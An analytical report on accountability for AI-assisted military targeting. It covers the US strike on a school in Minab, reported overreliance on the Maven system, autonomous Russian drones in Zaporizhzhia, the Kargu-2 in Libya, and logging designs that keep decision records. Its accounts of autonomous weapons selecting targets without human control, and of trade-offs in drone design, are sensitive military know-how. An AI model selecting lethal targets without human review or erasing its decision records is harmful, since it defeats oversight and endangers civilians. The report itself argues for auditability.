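On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but it is the only country in the war that fires Tomahawks, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), and an early American military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible.

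American target records still listed the building as part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The error was years old when the war began, and an American analyst had already spotted it. Investigators have traced much of what went wrong, which CENTCOM did not manage to do for the strike at al-Qaim. But the Pentagon has not published their report, so the public account depends on anonymous officials, satellite pictures and the work of outside groups.

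### The morning of the strike

The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reconstructs the morning from video, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. Staff at the school heard the news and called parents to come and collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across Iran were closing. A satellite image in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) shows the school still intact at 10:23. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

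The missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound. The Associated Press could not establish how many struck the school, but a UN fact-finding mission counted two, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Death counts also differ. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the final figure from Minab's prosecutor. Higher totals from Iranian state media and officials appear in a CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, and a Reuters report by Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

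| Source of the count | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars | 157 named, up to 168 in all | 123 of those named |
| Iranian state media, according to the Associated Press | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, according to Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials, according to Stewart and Ali | More than 175 | Not given separately |

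The number 168 appears in the table both as the total and as the number of children. It is much more plausible as the total, because the prosecutor, Airwars and the UN mission all put the number of children between 120 and 123.

The blast left many bodies unrecognisable. By the end of the day, doctors had counted at least 108 bodies and warned that the figure was probably too low. Iran shut down the internet, kept out most foreign journalists and published no list of names. Airwars spent months identifying victims from public sources, so its 157 names are the best-supported minimum. The UN mission's figures match Airwars' exactly and may rest partly on the same names.

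### How a school stayed in the target database

The building was once part of the neighbouring IRGC base. Iran fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade ago. Commercial satellite images show that the dividing walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, and a 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation that reported these details. Amnesty International's image from December 2025 shows people in front of the school.

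In 2019 an American analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the finding never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards but nobody updated the database. An American official similarly told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

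MIDB, the database at the centre of this system, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs it and has been trying to replace it with an automated system called MARS, but the transition is years behind schedule. GAO, the audit agency that investigated the Patriot failure at Dhahran, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

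Old imagery may not fully explain the mistake. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that planners used seven-year-old pictures, which would date them to about 2019. The walls, the pitch and the playground markings were there by then. If both reports are right, the planners' pictures may have shown a school. Newer pictures would have helped only if somebody had examined them and asked what the building was for.

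Several later checks could have caught the mistake. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, but Wes Bryant, who worked in its civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that staff knew the lists were out of date. American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional step in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting.

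Staff should have reviewed the target again in the last day or two before the strike. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), staff usually recheck each target at this stage and, if they notice anything odd, can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. A reviewer who saw only the old information would have had little reason to request this comparison.

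Commanders did have a more general reason to be suspicious. Cohen reports that the databases contained warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Their account is the most direct evidence that haste contributed to the deaths.

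### What the pace of the first day can explain

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long anyone had to check each target, because most of the checking should have happened earlier. A fixed site like the Minab base could have been on CENTCOM's target list for years.

Nobody has published how long staff had for the final review, so this rough estimate assumes two eight-hour days. Reviewing 1,000 targets at half an hour each would take 500 hours, which about 32 analysts could finish in that time. If a proper check took four hours, the job would need 250 analysts. CENTCOM could probably have found 32 analysts for the opening of a major war, but perhaps not 250.

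Staff could have identified the Minab school without a four-hour check. Albergotti notes that a simple internet search could have revealed it, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Staff could also have used the warnings in the databases to decide which entries to check first. With so little time, a quick search of every outdated entry near a populated area would have been far more useful than a thorough study of a few.

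A slower campaign would have begun with the same wrong database entry, because the analyst's note had been in an unlinked tool for nearly seven years, but it would have given staff more chances to notice the error. A higher tempo also means that database errors cause more mistaken strikes each day. If one entry in a hundred concealed a school or a clinic, a force striking 50 targets a day would hit one every two days on average, while a force striking 1,000 would hit ten a day. Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that AI likewise turns bad data into bad results at greater speed and scale.

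Staff cuts made the shortage of time worse. The Pentagon had dismantled most of its civilian-harm units, and Erfan, citing Bloomberg, reports that CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site. On the same assumption of half an hour per target, ten people could have reviewed 320 targets in two working days, and one person 32. Even the full team would have left two thirds of the first day's targets unreviewed, so it would have had to choose well which ones to review.

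The shortage also predated the cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

The United States and Israel chose when to begin, and the targeted buildings were fixed, so the enemy did not force the timing. The attackers had military reasons to hit the base early. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, described it to Congress as an active cruise missile site, and an attacker loses surprise after the first day. But planners could have struck the missile facilities first and left any building with outdated intelligence until someone had checked it.

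### Conflicting accounts of AI's role

Two and a half weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that people were to blame, not AI. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, reasoned that Minab was a fixed target that planners would have chosen in advance from a list CENTCOM had compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. The sources thought analysts had missed public information about the school and changes in the satellite images, and that AI would probably have done better.

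Bloomberg reported in September that AI had played a larger part in the strike, citing people involved in the unreleased inquiry. According to EconoTimes' summary, military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and the Maven Smart System then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Erfan adds that some expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab entry.

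Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, which goes further than his text. The text attributes the strike to overreliance on AI, outdated intelligence and the loss of civilian-harm staff.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

These accounts are compatible. Analysts could have failed to correct the database, Maven could have worked as designed when it passed on the wrong entry, and officers could have wrongly assumed that the software had checked it. Palantir's denial does not contradict this, because it concerns defects in the software, not how much officers trusted it.

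All the sources have interests at stake, including Palantir, which has contracts to protect. Albergotti's sources spoke before investigators had submitted their findings, and several seem to have described normal practice rather than what happened with this target. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence, but officials in a command that approved the strike may find it convenient to put part of the blame on a machine.

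Part of Bloomberg's account also does not fit easily with Cohen's. If the databases contained warnings that the intelligence was old, and senior commanders went ahead anyway, they might have ignored a warning from Maven too. Commanders may have bypassed the warnings while junior staff, who had not seen them, relied on Maven. But the more the bypassed warnings contributed to the mistake, the less trust in AI is needed to explain it.

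"AI" can also refer to different systems and tasks here. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in March that Maven also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed munitions and lines of attack. Maven could therefore have planned the attack on Minab without choosing the target. The Decoder relays earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a narrower role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. Neither source cites any Claude output about Minab.

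### What evidence would settle the dispute

The history of the Minab entry on CENTCOM's target list would be the most useful record. If planners had approved the site for a first-day strike before they consulted Maven, its recommendation changed little. If the entry had sat unused for years until Maven ranked it highly, the software contributed much more to the attack.

Maven's own log could show which database record it used and what an officer saw on the screen. The age of the imagery is particularly important, because an officer who saw a date of 2019 beside the picture and approved the target anyway made a different mistake from one whose screen showed no date. Training manuals and the contract with Palantir would show whether anyone had told officers that Maven checked the underlying intelligence, or whether they had only assumed it did.

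Investigators could test whether officers trusted Maven too much by comparing the first day's targets that Maven recommended with those from other sources. If officers opened the imagery for most of the other targets but skipped it for Maven's, that would be strong evidence of overreliance. If they skipped it equally often for both, the deadline is a better explanation. With more than 1,000 targets, investigators should have enough cases, provided the system logged which files officers opened.

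Running February's software with the analyst's 2019 note added to the inputs would show whether Maven still recommended the site, and so how much of the failure came from the missing link between databases. Replaying the original inputs would help less, because it would only confirm the log. CENTCOM and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, so testing the note's effect depends on someone having kept the February version.

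Establishing that a person made the final decision would not resolve much, because the dispute is over what the people involved relied on. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a person had made the decision, though EconoTimes makes clear that this was his own assessment. People also make the decision in Bloomberg's account. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The officer in Gaza gave his approval after spending 20 seconds on each target.

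### What officials knew, and when

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials quoted by Bloomberg and cited by Erfan. The official who spoke to the Associated Press, however, said the military knew at once that it had carried out strikes nearby but needed time to verify that one had hit a school. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the standard battle damage assessment, which establish whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. Cohen reports that these stages pointed to American responsibility. On 5 March Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had reached the same conclusion.

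President Trump was meanwhile blaming Iran. Within two weeks of the strike, The New York Times published the preliminary finding that CENTCOM had used coordinates from a DIA database that still listed the school as part of the base. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a fuller investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM. The general submitted findings to CENTCOM in April.

Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Cooper told Congress on 19 May, 80 days after the strike, that the investigation was "coming to an end". He also testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In July, about three months after CENTCOM received the findings, Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." By then investigators had traced the error as far as a single note from 2019. Their findings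 might leave some questions open, but investigators could clearly establish the main course of events.

The military did not order the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that agencies with a role in the strike should not take part. That argument has some merit, because the DIA runs the database that contained the error. But the agency had already helped with the earlier stages, and one source said its review would have supplied evidence without deciding who was at fault.

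That source also suggested that leaders at the Pentagon and CENTCOM had a less respectable motive, which was to avoid a repeat of 2025. That year, a third-stage review undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the administration later fired the DIA's director. The allegation comes from an anonymous critic, but it is consistent with how tightly CENTCOM controlled the findings.

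CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. Cohen's sources said the material could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran avoid similar mistakes. At Dhahran, the US Army had Israeli data about Patriot's clock error but failed to explain the danger to its own crews in time. CENTCOM took a comparable risk by withholding lessons about its databases from people who were still using them.

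Lawmakers have repeatedly asked for the findings. More than two dozen Democratic senators wrote on 13 July, demanding disclosure within a week, an unclassified version and a plan to prevent a similar strike. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a public release date by 26 October. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, and that the report had been nearly finished for months.

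On 23 October, 237 days after the strike, EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had still not announced a release date. The Vincennes inquiry took 47 days from the shooting to the defense secretary's approval. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

Part of the delay in the Minab investigation may be reasonable. The official who spoke to Cohen said CENTCOM needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military. Examining years of database work takes longer than reconstructing seven minutes on a ship. But the extra work does not explain why the Pentagon would hold back a nearly finished report until after an election, or why it has published no unclassified summary.

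Withholding the report also limits what outsiders can establish about blame. On 17 September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission concluded that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), a news story for Antiwar.com. The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

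Recklessness depends largely on which risks people knew about and ignored. Satellite images can show that the building was recognisably a school, but not whether a commander saw a warning about old intelligence and dismissed it. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. If Cohen's sources are right, the American files contain the evidence the mission needed, and that evidence could also help a commander who never saw a warning.

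### CENTCOM's changes and more checking by AI

Without waiting for the report's release, CENTCOM has changed how it selects targets. With Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, it altered the Maven software to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that CENTCOM now uses more public information about civilian activity around targets and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

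Palantir has added the kind of check that it said was not its responsibility. Erfan reads this as a fix for the gap that investigators identified, but it does not prove that the earlier software was defective, because a company can improve a product after an accident it did not cause. The change shows that the check was technically feasible by September at the latest.

The Minab error is a good candidate for automated checking, because the evidence was public and the changes to the building were visible from above. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. If it flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets, staff would have 50 to examine. At half an hour each, that is 25 hours of work, which four analysts could do in a day.

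Officers might stop looking at the other 950 targets. Some of Bloomberg's sources said that staff had already trusted Maven to catch stale intelligence when it had no such function, and they will have more reason to trust it now. The check could miss a school with no website and no playground. Shanahan warned in Albergotti's article about "short-circuiting critical human review". CENTCOM could measure this risk by having people examine a random sample of unflagged targets and count the errors Maven missed.

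Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself. If it flags a building as a school, someone must enter the correction in MIDB, or another planner using the database without Maven could select the building again. The 2019 finding did not lead to such a correction. The military therefore needs to record who received each warning, what they decided and whether anyone updated the database.

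## Attack drones that keep working without a radio link

Most of the evidence about Minab is on American servers, where the Pentagon can read it and could publish it. An attack drone without a radio link stores the evidence of its attack on board, and the explosion usually destroys that evidence along with the drone. Russia and Ukraine fly drones whose software can finish an attack after jamming cuts off the operator, and Russia has been testing some with no link to an operator at all.

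### How jamming moved tracking onto the drone

A pilot steers a typical Ukrainian attack drone by watching live video from its camera. The commands and the video both travel by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise, and a drone that loses them during its final dive usually crashes. Breaking Defense (2025) notes that a tired, frightened or badly trained pilot can lose a drone in the same way.

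Developers therefore gave the drone a small computer to steer it over the last stretch. The pilot flies towards the target and selects it. Software then tracks the selected object from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it without further commands. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that such software recognises targets from about 1 kilometre away in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions.

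The study found that automated navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs an average of 1.3 drones per hit instead of nearly seven. These figures come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom have products to sell, but even half the improvement would matter a great deal to an army short of trained pilots.

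Adoption started slowly. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, but Breaking Defense reports that only 10,000 definitely used AI guidance. By August 2026, an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment was describing drones that complete their missions after Russian jamming cuts the link, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). In October, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) described growing use on both sides and explained why jamming may be losing its effect.

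### Who chooses the target

A person still picks the target for most of these drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* made this point in June 2025. A year later, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) still described pilots flying Ukrainian drones by hand until neural networks took over near the target. The Russian Molniya drones that attacked the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 appear to have been different. The table compares the two designs, and its Molniya column follows the account of Ukrainian investigators.

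| Function | Ukrainian drone with last-stretch guidance | Molniya at Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the destination | Operator | Operator, before launch |
| Flying there | Operator, over the video link | Software, using stored pictures of the terrain |
| Choosing the particular target | Operator, before the link fails | Software, from categories it learned in training |
| Steering the last stretch | Software | Software |
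| Calling off the attack | Operator, until the link fails | Nobody after launch |

The Ukrainian drone is not an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense, because a person selected the object it hits. If the investigators are right, the Molniya is an autonomous weapon system. CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override the automated functions, but they need a radio link to do so. They therefore lose this safeguard when the link is jammed, which is when the software is most useful.

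This difference also determines how much evidence survives. The Ukrainian operator's screen showed the target at the moment of selection, and if a recorder on the ground kept that video, investigators would lose only the last stretch of the flight. With the Molniya, they would have no record of anything after launch, including the choice of target.

Official descriptions may not make clear which kind of drone was involved. When CSIS did its research, Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and its forces often called any uncrewed aircraft "autonomous". So a report that calls a drone autonomous may not show who chose the target.

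### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, explains why Ukrainian experts believe no person was steering it. The Molniyas they examined had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.

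Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in the wreckage, small civilian computers costing a few hundred dollars. The data was not encrypted, so experts could open the stored terrain pictures and read code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the software was trained to attack. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the software looked for propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building beside the petrol station and exploded there.

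The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was flying the drone by radio. They are weaker evidence that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates. The code is better evidence of software targeting. However, Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones other than the one that killed the three civilians. If the code came from another drone, that conclusion depends on the whole group having run the same software. This is likely for drones launched together, but Russia was still testing the system and might have loaded different versions to compare them.

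It is unknown what the software detected in the last few seconds. It may have found a propane tank and then steered badly, or it may have mistaken part of the building for a tank. Either error could have caused the same explosion in the same place. The most important decision in the attack was to send armed drones to a petrol station in a city, and the recovered modules also do not appear to show who made it.

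Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. There may have been earlier undocumented cases, because Russia had been testing such drones around Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine has been testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests, but this is only weak reassurance because such weapons leave so little evidence of how they chose their targets.

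### Twenty seconds of evidence

A hypothetical drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its control link 500 metres from its target, 20 seconds before it arrives. Its camera produces video at 5 megabits a second, or 100 megabits in that time. If a weak outgoing link still carries 1 kilobit a second, the drone can send 20 kilobits before it arrives. Sending the whole video at that rate would take nearly 28 hours.

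| Outgoing link | Data sent in 20 seconds | What reaches the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 5 megabits a second | 12.5 megabytes | All the video |
| 1 kilobit a second | 2.5 kilobytes | About 25 records of 100 bytes each |
| None | 0 | Nothing |

A 100-byte record can hold the time, the drone's position, the software's label and score for the target, and a short code for the software version. It takes 0.8 seconds to send. A reviewer could see from it that the software had labelled something a lorry with a score of 0.87, but could not check whether the object was a lorry.

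A better use of the link would be to send one very small picture, which the reviewer could compare with the label. A blurred image of 2 kilobytes would take 16 seconds to send, leaving time for five short records. The drone would have to take the picture at the start of the 20 seconds, so the picture would not show any later change, such as a person walking into view. Real links use part of their capacity to correct errors, so less data than this would get through.

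A drone may well still be able to send some records after its operator loses control of it. A jammer works by overwhelming a receiver. The drone's receiver, which picks up commands, is close to the enemy, while the operator's receiver, which picks up the drone's records, is usually much farther from the jammer. But an enemy can jam the operator's receiver too, and some drones, like those at Zaporizhzhia, have no radio.

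The drone can store the video instead. Even the cheapest memory card holds far more than 12.5 megabytes, but it has to survive an explosion a few centimetres away. Crash-protected memory adds cost and weight, and Ukrainian developers build these drones from cheap chips and free software because they expect to lose them. If a drone costs $500 and a protected recorder costs $1,000, adding the recorder triples the price, and a buyer would reasonably prefer three drones without recorders to one with a recorder.

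If the link had worked, the operator would have received video of the last 20 seconds. But a jammed drone without onboard guidance would probably have crashed short of the target, and there would have been no attack to investigate. Resilience therefore makes possible attacks that nobody can watch, and the number of attacks with missing evidence grows as the software improves.

### Why armies do not want drones to keep records

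Drone designers also have security reasons to avoid keeping records. A transmission can give away the drone's position, which matters little 20 seconds from impact but much more on a long approach. A group that transmits nothing, like the one at Zaporizhzhia, is harder to detect.

A log captured by the enemy may be worse. The route can lead back to the launch site, the list of target categories reveals what the attacker considers worth hitting, and the scores could help the enemy build decoys that fool the software. The software is also valuable. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, and that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software to slow this down.

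Encryption keeps the record but limits who can read it. The owner's investigators can read it if they recover the drone, but anyone else needs the owner's cooperation. Ukrainian experts learned what the Molniya drones were looking for because the Russians had left the modules unencrypted. Russian developers now have a strong reason to encrypt the next version, and Ukraine's own encryption would likewise prevent Russian or international investigators from reading its drones' records.

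Erasure on capture is more destructive. A designer can program a drone to wipe its memory if it lands without exploding or if someone opens the case. Drones that fail to explode are the ones most likely to reach investigators intact, so this feature deprives both investigators and the owner of the best evidence available. An investigator who finds an empty memory cannot tell whether the drone erased a record or never made one, and an army with something to hide can say it erased the record for security.

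Designers could have the drone erase its software and stored route but keep a short log that only headquarters can decrypt. The enemy would learn nothing useful from the log, and a later inquiry could ask headquarters to open it. A launch site may stop being sensitive within days, once the unit moves, whereas the software may stay sensitive until developers replace it. An army that withholds records on security grounds should therefore be able to release the route and launch time long before the code.

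### What can still be saved

Much of a decision record exists before the drone takes off. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers drones but not weapons specifically, includes versioned policies, tamper-evident logs and clear boundaries of responsibility among the requirements for accountability. When launching an attack drone, the unit could store a file that nobody can change unnoticed. The file would hold the exact software, the permitted target categories, the area and time limits, and the name of the person who approved the mission.

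This adds no weight to the drone, uses no radio link and causes no delay in the final seconds. If the launch file is missing, poor specification is therefore to blame, even when jamming explains the missing video. Sealing the software is especially important because Ukrainian developers favour small models that they can retrain and update quickly, according to CSIS.

The launch file records only what the drone was allowed to do. Investigators who have the sealed software could run it on pictures of the site taken from different heights and angles. If it labelled the building beside the Zaporizhzhia petrol station as a propane tank in half the pictures, a recognition error would be a likely explanation. If it never did so, they would suspect the steering. The original video no longer exists, so this test can show how the software tends to label the site but cannot replay what it did during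 the flight.

Other drones can relay some records of what happens in flight. CSIS notes that units can fit the same small drones with relay equipment. An airborne relay can pass signals over a hill or across a longer distance, and even a link of 1 kilobit a second would carry the short records in the example. But the relay also has to transmit, which exposes it, and a jammer near the target may still block the signal from the attack drone to the relay.

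An observer drone is more promising because it does not need a link. It can film the attack from a distance, store the video and fly home. Much of this footage probably exists already, because reconnaissance drones find and track targets for Ukrainian attack drones. Extra observers would add some cost, but guidance software has reduced the number of drones needed for an attack. CSIS reports that units can often achieve with one or two drones what once took eight or nine, so a unit that sends two instead of eight could add an observer and still use five fewer drones.

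The observer's video would show who was near the target, where the drone struck and whether it turned at the last moment, but not what the software recognised. The attacker would own the footage, and armies tend to publish the strikes that went well. A rule that units keep all observer footage for a fixed period would matter more than having the camera.

Wreckage usually lands on the enemy's side of the front, so the attacker's own investigators rarely see it, and the people who can examine it have the strongest motive to blame the attacker. Intact wreckage comes mostly from drones that malfunctioned, so it may mislead investigators about how the rest behave. Outside confirmation helps. Nvidia agreed that the photographed parts were its modules, but it could not verify what the code did.

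If an army can adopt only one of these measures, it should seal the launch file. The sealed file preserves the software version and the chain of authority for every attack, regardless of jamming. For attacks near civilians, the army should next add observer drones to record the scene, which the launch file does not show.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Investigators without the launch file or the operator's records may be unable to establish even whether software chose the target. A United Nations panel of experts (2021) faced this problem while monitoring an arms embargo in Libya. The panel reported that in 2020, when Turkey was backing the government in Tripoli against General Khalifa Haftar's forces, drones had "hunted down" convoys and retreating troops. It described the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target, as an autonomous weapon programmed to attack without a data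 link to its operator.

The report caused alarm. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* described the incident as possibly the first time an autonomous drone had killed people. Gizmodo Australia quoted the researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who called it "a new chapter in autonomous weapons".

The panel wrote that combat drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had attacked the convoys, so it did not attribute any particular attack to a Kargu-2. It described how the weapons were programmed but gave no date, place or victim for an attack in autonomous mode. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, notes that the panel did not say for certain that these systems killed anyone.

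Some later accounts also misread the passage on casualties. An article from The Verge, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprinted in its legal casebook, says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" because of the drones. In the panel's text, that phrase follows a sentence about Pantsir air-defence systems and most naturally refers to the loss of those systems.

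The panel published little evidence that an outsider could check. Its footnote for this part of the report lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, published analyses, its own work and social media commentary. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic. Turkey was among the countries that did not give the panel detailed answers about arms transfers. The panel had little need to prove that the drone operated autonomously, because sending it to Libya broke the embargo either way.

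Statements from the manufacturer, STM, do not settle the matter. Gizmodo Australia reported that STM described two operating modes, autonomous and manual. After the UN report, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives little weight to claims of either autonomy or human control, because arms makers exaggerate AI in their advertising and users have reasons to insist that a person was in control.

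Physical evidence from Libya is less helpful than it was at Zaporizhzhia. A pilot cannot have flown a Molniya by radio if it had no antenna. Live Science reported that remnants in Libya came from a Kargu-2, which establishes that the drone was there. But a Kargu-2 needs a radio for its manual mode, so finding a radio in the wreckage would not show which mode the operator had chosen. UNIDIR warns that even examining a weapon's insides may not reveal what it can do.

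The operator's control unit would be a better source because it was on the ground with the people who launched the drone and should have survived the strike. If it logged the mode and the last command before impact, it could show whether a person had picked the target, even if the link failed immediately afterwards. If nobody kept its log, the fault lies with the specification or the military unit's procedures. If the log exists, the Libyan or Turkish forces that hold it have not made it public.

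## Logging designs that do not slow the decision

A weapon that has lost its radio link can still keep a full decision record by storing it locally. The delay from logging depends mainly on which step the software waits for before acting. Copying a record into memory takes microseconds, and writing it to local storage usually takes milliseconds. Confirmation from a distant server can take most of a second, or never arrive.

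### One decision through a recorder

Consider an invented air-defence computer that makes a decision every 100 milliseconds. In each cycle it takes in new radar and camera data, scores the objects it is tracking and recommends whether to fire. It uses asynchronous logging, which means that it does not wait for a record to reach storage before it continues. Each record goes through five steps:

1. The decision program copies the record, about 2 kilobytes, into a reserved area of memory called a buffer.
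2. The program starts on the next decision.
3. A separate recording program takes records from the buffer and writes them to local storage once a second.
4. The recorder seals those ten records as a batch by computing a short code from their contents, which lets a reviewer detect later changes.
5. When a link is available, the recorder sends the sealed batches to headquarters. It keeps its own copy at least until headquarters confirms receipt.

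Only the copying delays the decision. At ten decisions a second, the log grows by 20 kilobytes a second, or 72 megabytes an hour, so a 32-gigabyte memory card would hold more than 18 days of records.

The drawback is that if a missile destroys the computer but not its storage, investigators lose the records of up to ten decisions that were still in memory, probably the ones they most want. The recorder can reduce this loss by saving immediately when something important happens, such as an operator approving a shot or the system switching to automatic fire.

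Rarer events belong in the same log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes storing approvals, waivers and version changes alongside technical events, so that a reviewer can find out who authorised the software that was running. A weapon's software changes far less often than ten times a second, so these entries would add almost nothing to the logging load.

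### Waiting for a distant server

The alternative is to act only after a remote server confirms that it has stored the record. This protects the evidence better, because the copy survives if the weapon is destroyed. But a request and its reply through a geostationary satellite, 36,000 kilometres up, take nearly half a second at the speed of light. With processing, 600 milliseconds is a reasonable assumption. The hypothetical computer would then need 700 milliseconds per decision and make 1.4 decisions a second instead of ten. A Scud flying at 2,000 metres a second would travel 1,400 metres between decisions instead of 200.

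A link through satellites in low orbit is much faster. With a round trip of 50 milliseconds, the computer would make between six and seven decisions a second, but it would still make none if an enemy jammed the link.

Delays in real software can exceed this simple sum. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a program that decides what AI agents may do and answers only after a database has stored its decision. Shaw added 500 milliseconds to every exchange between the program and the database. Clients asked for 30 decisions a second and received 0.12, or about one every eight seconds. Each record needed at least four exchanges, and other requests had to queue behind it. When Shaw cut the connection, the program refused nearly every request until the connection returned.

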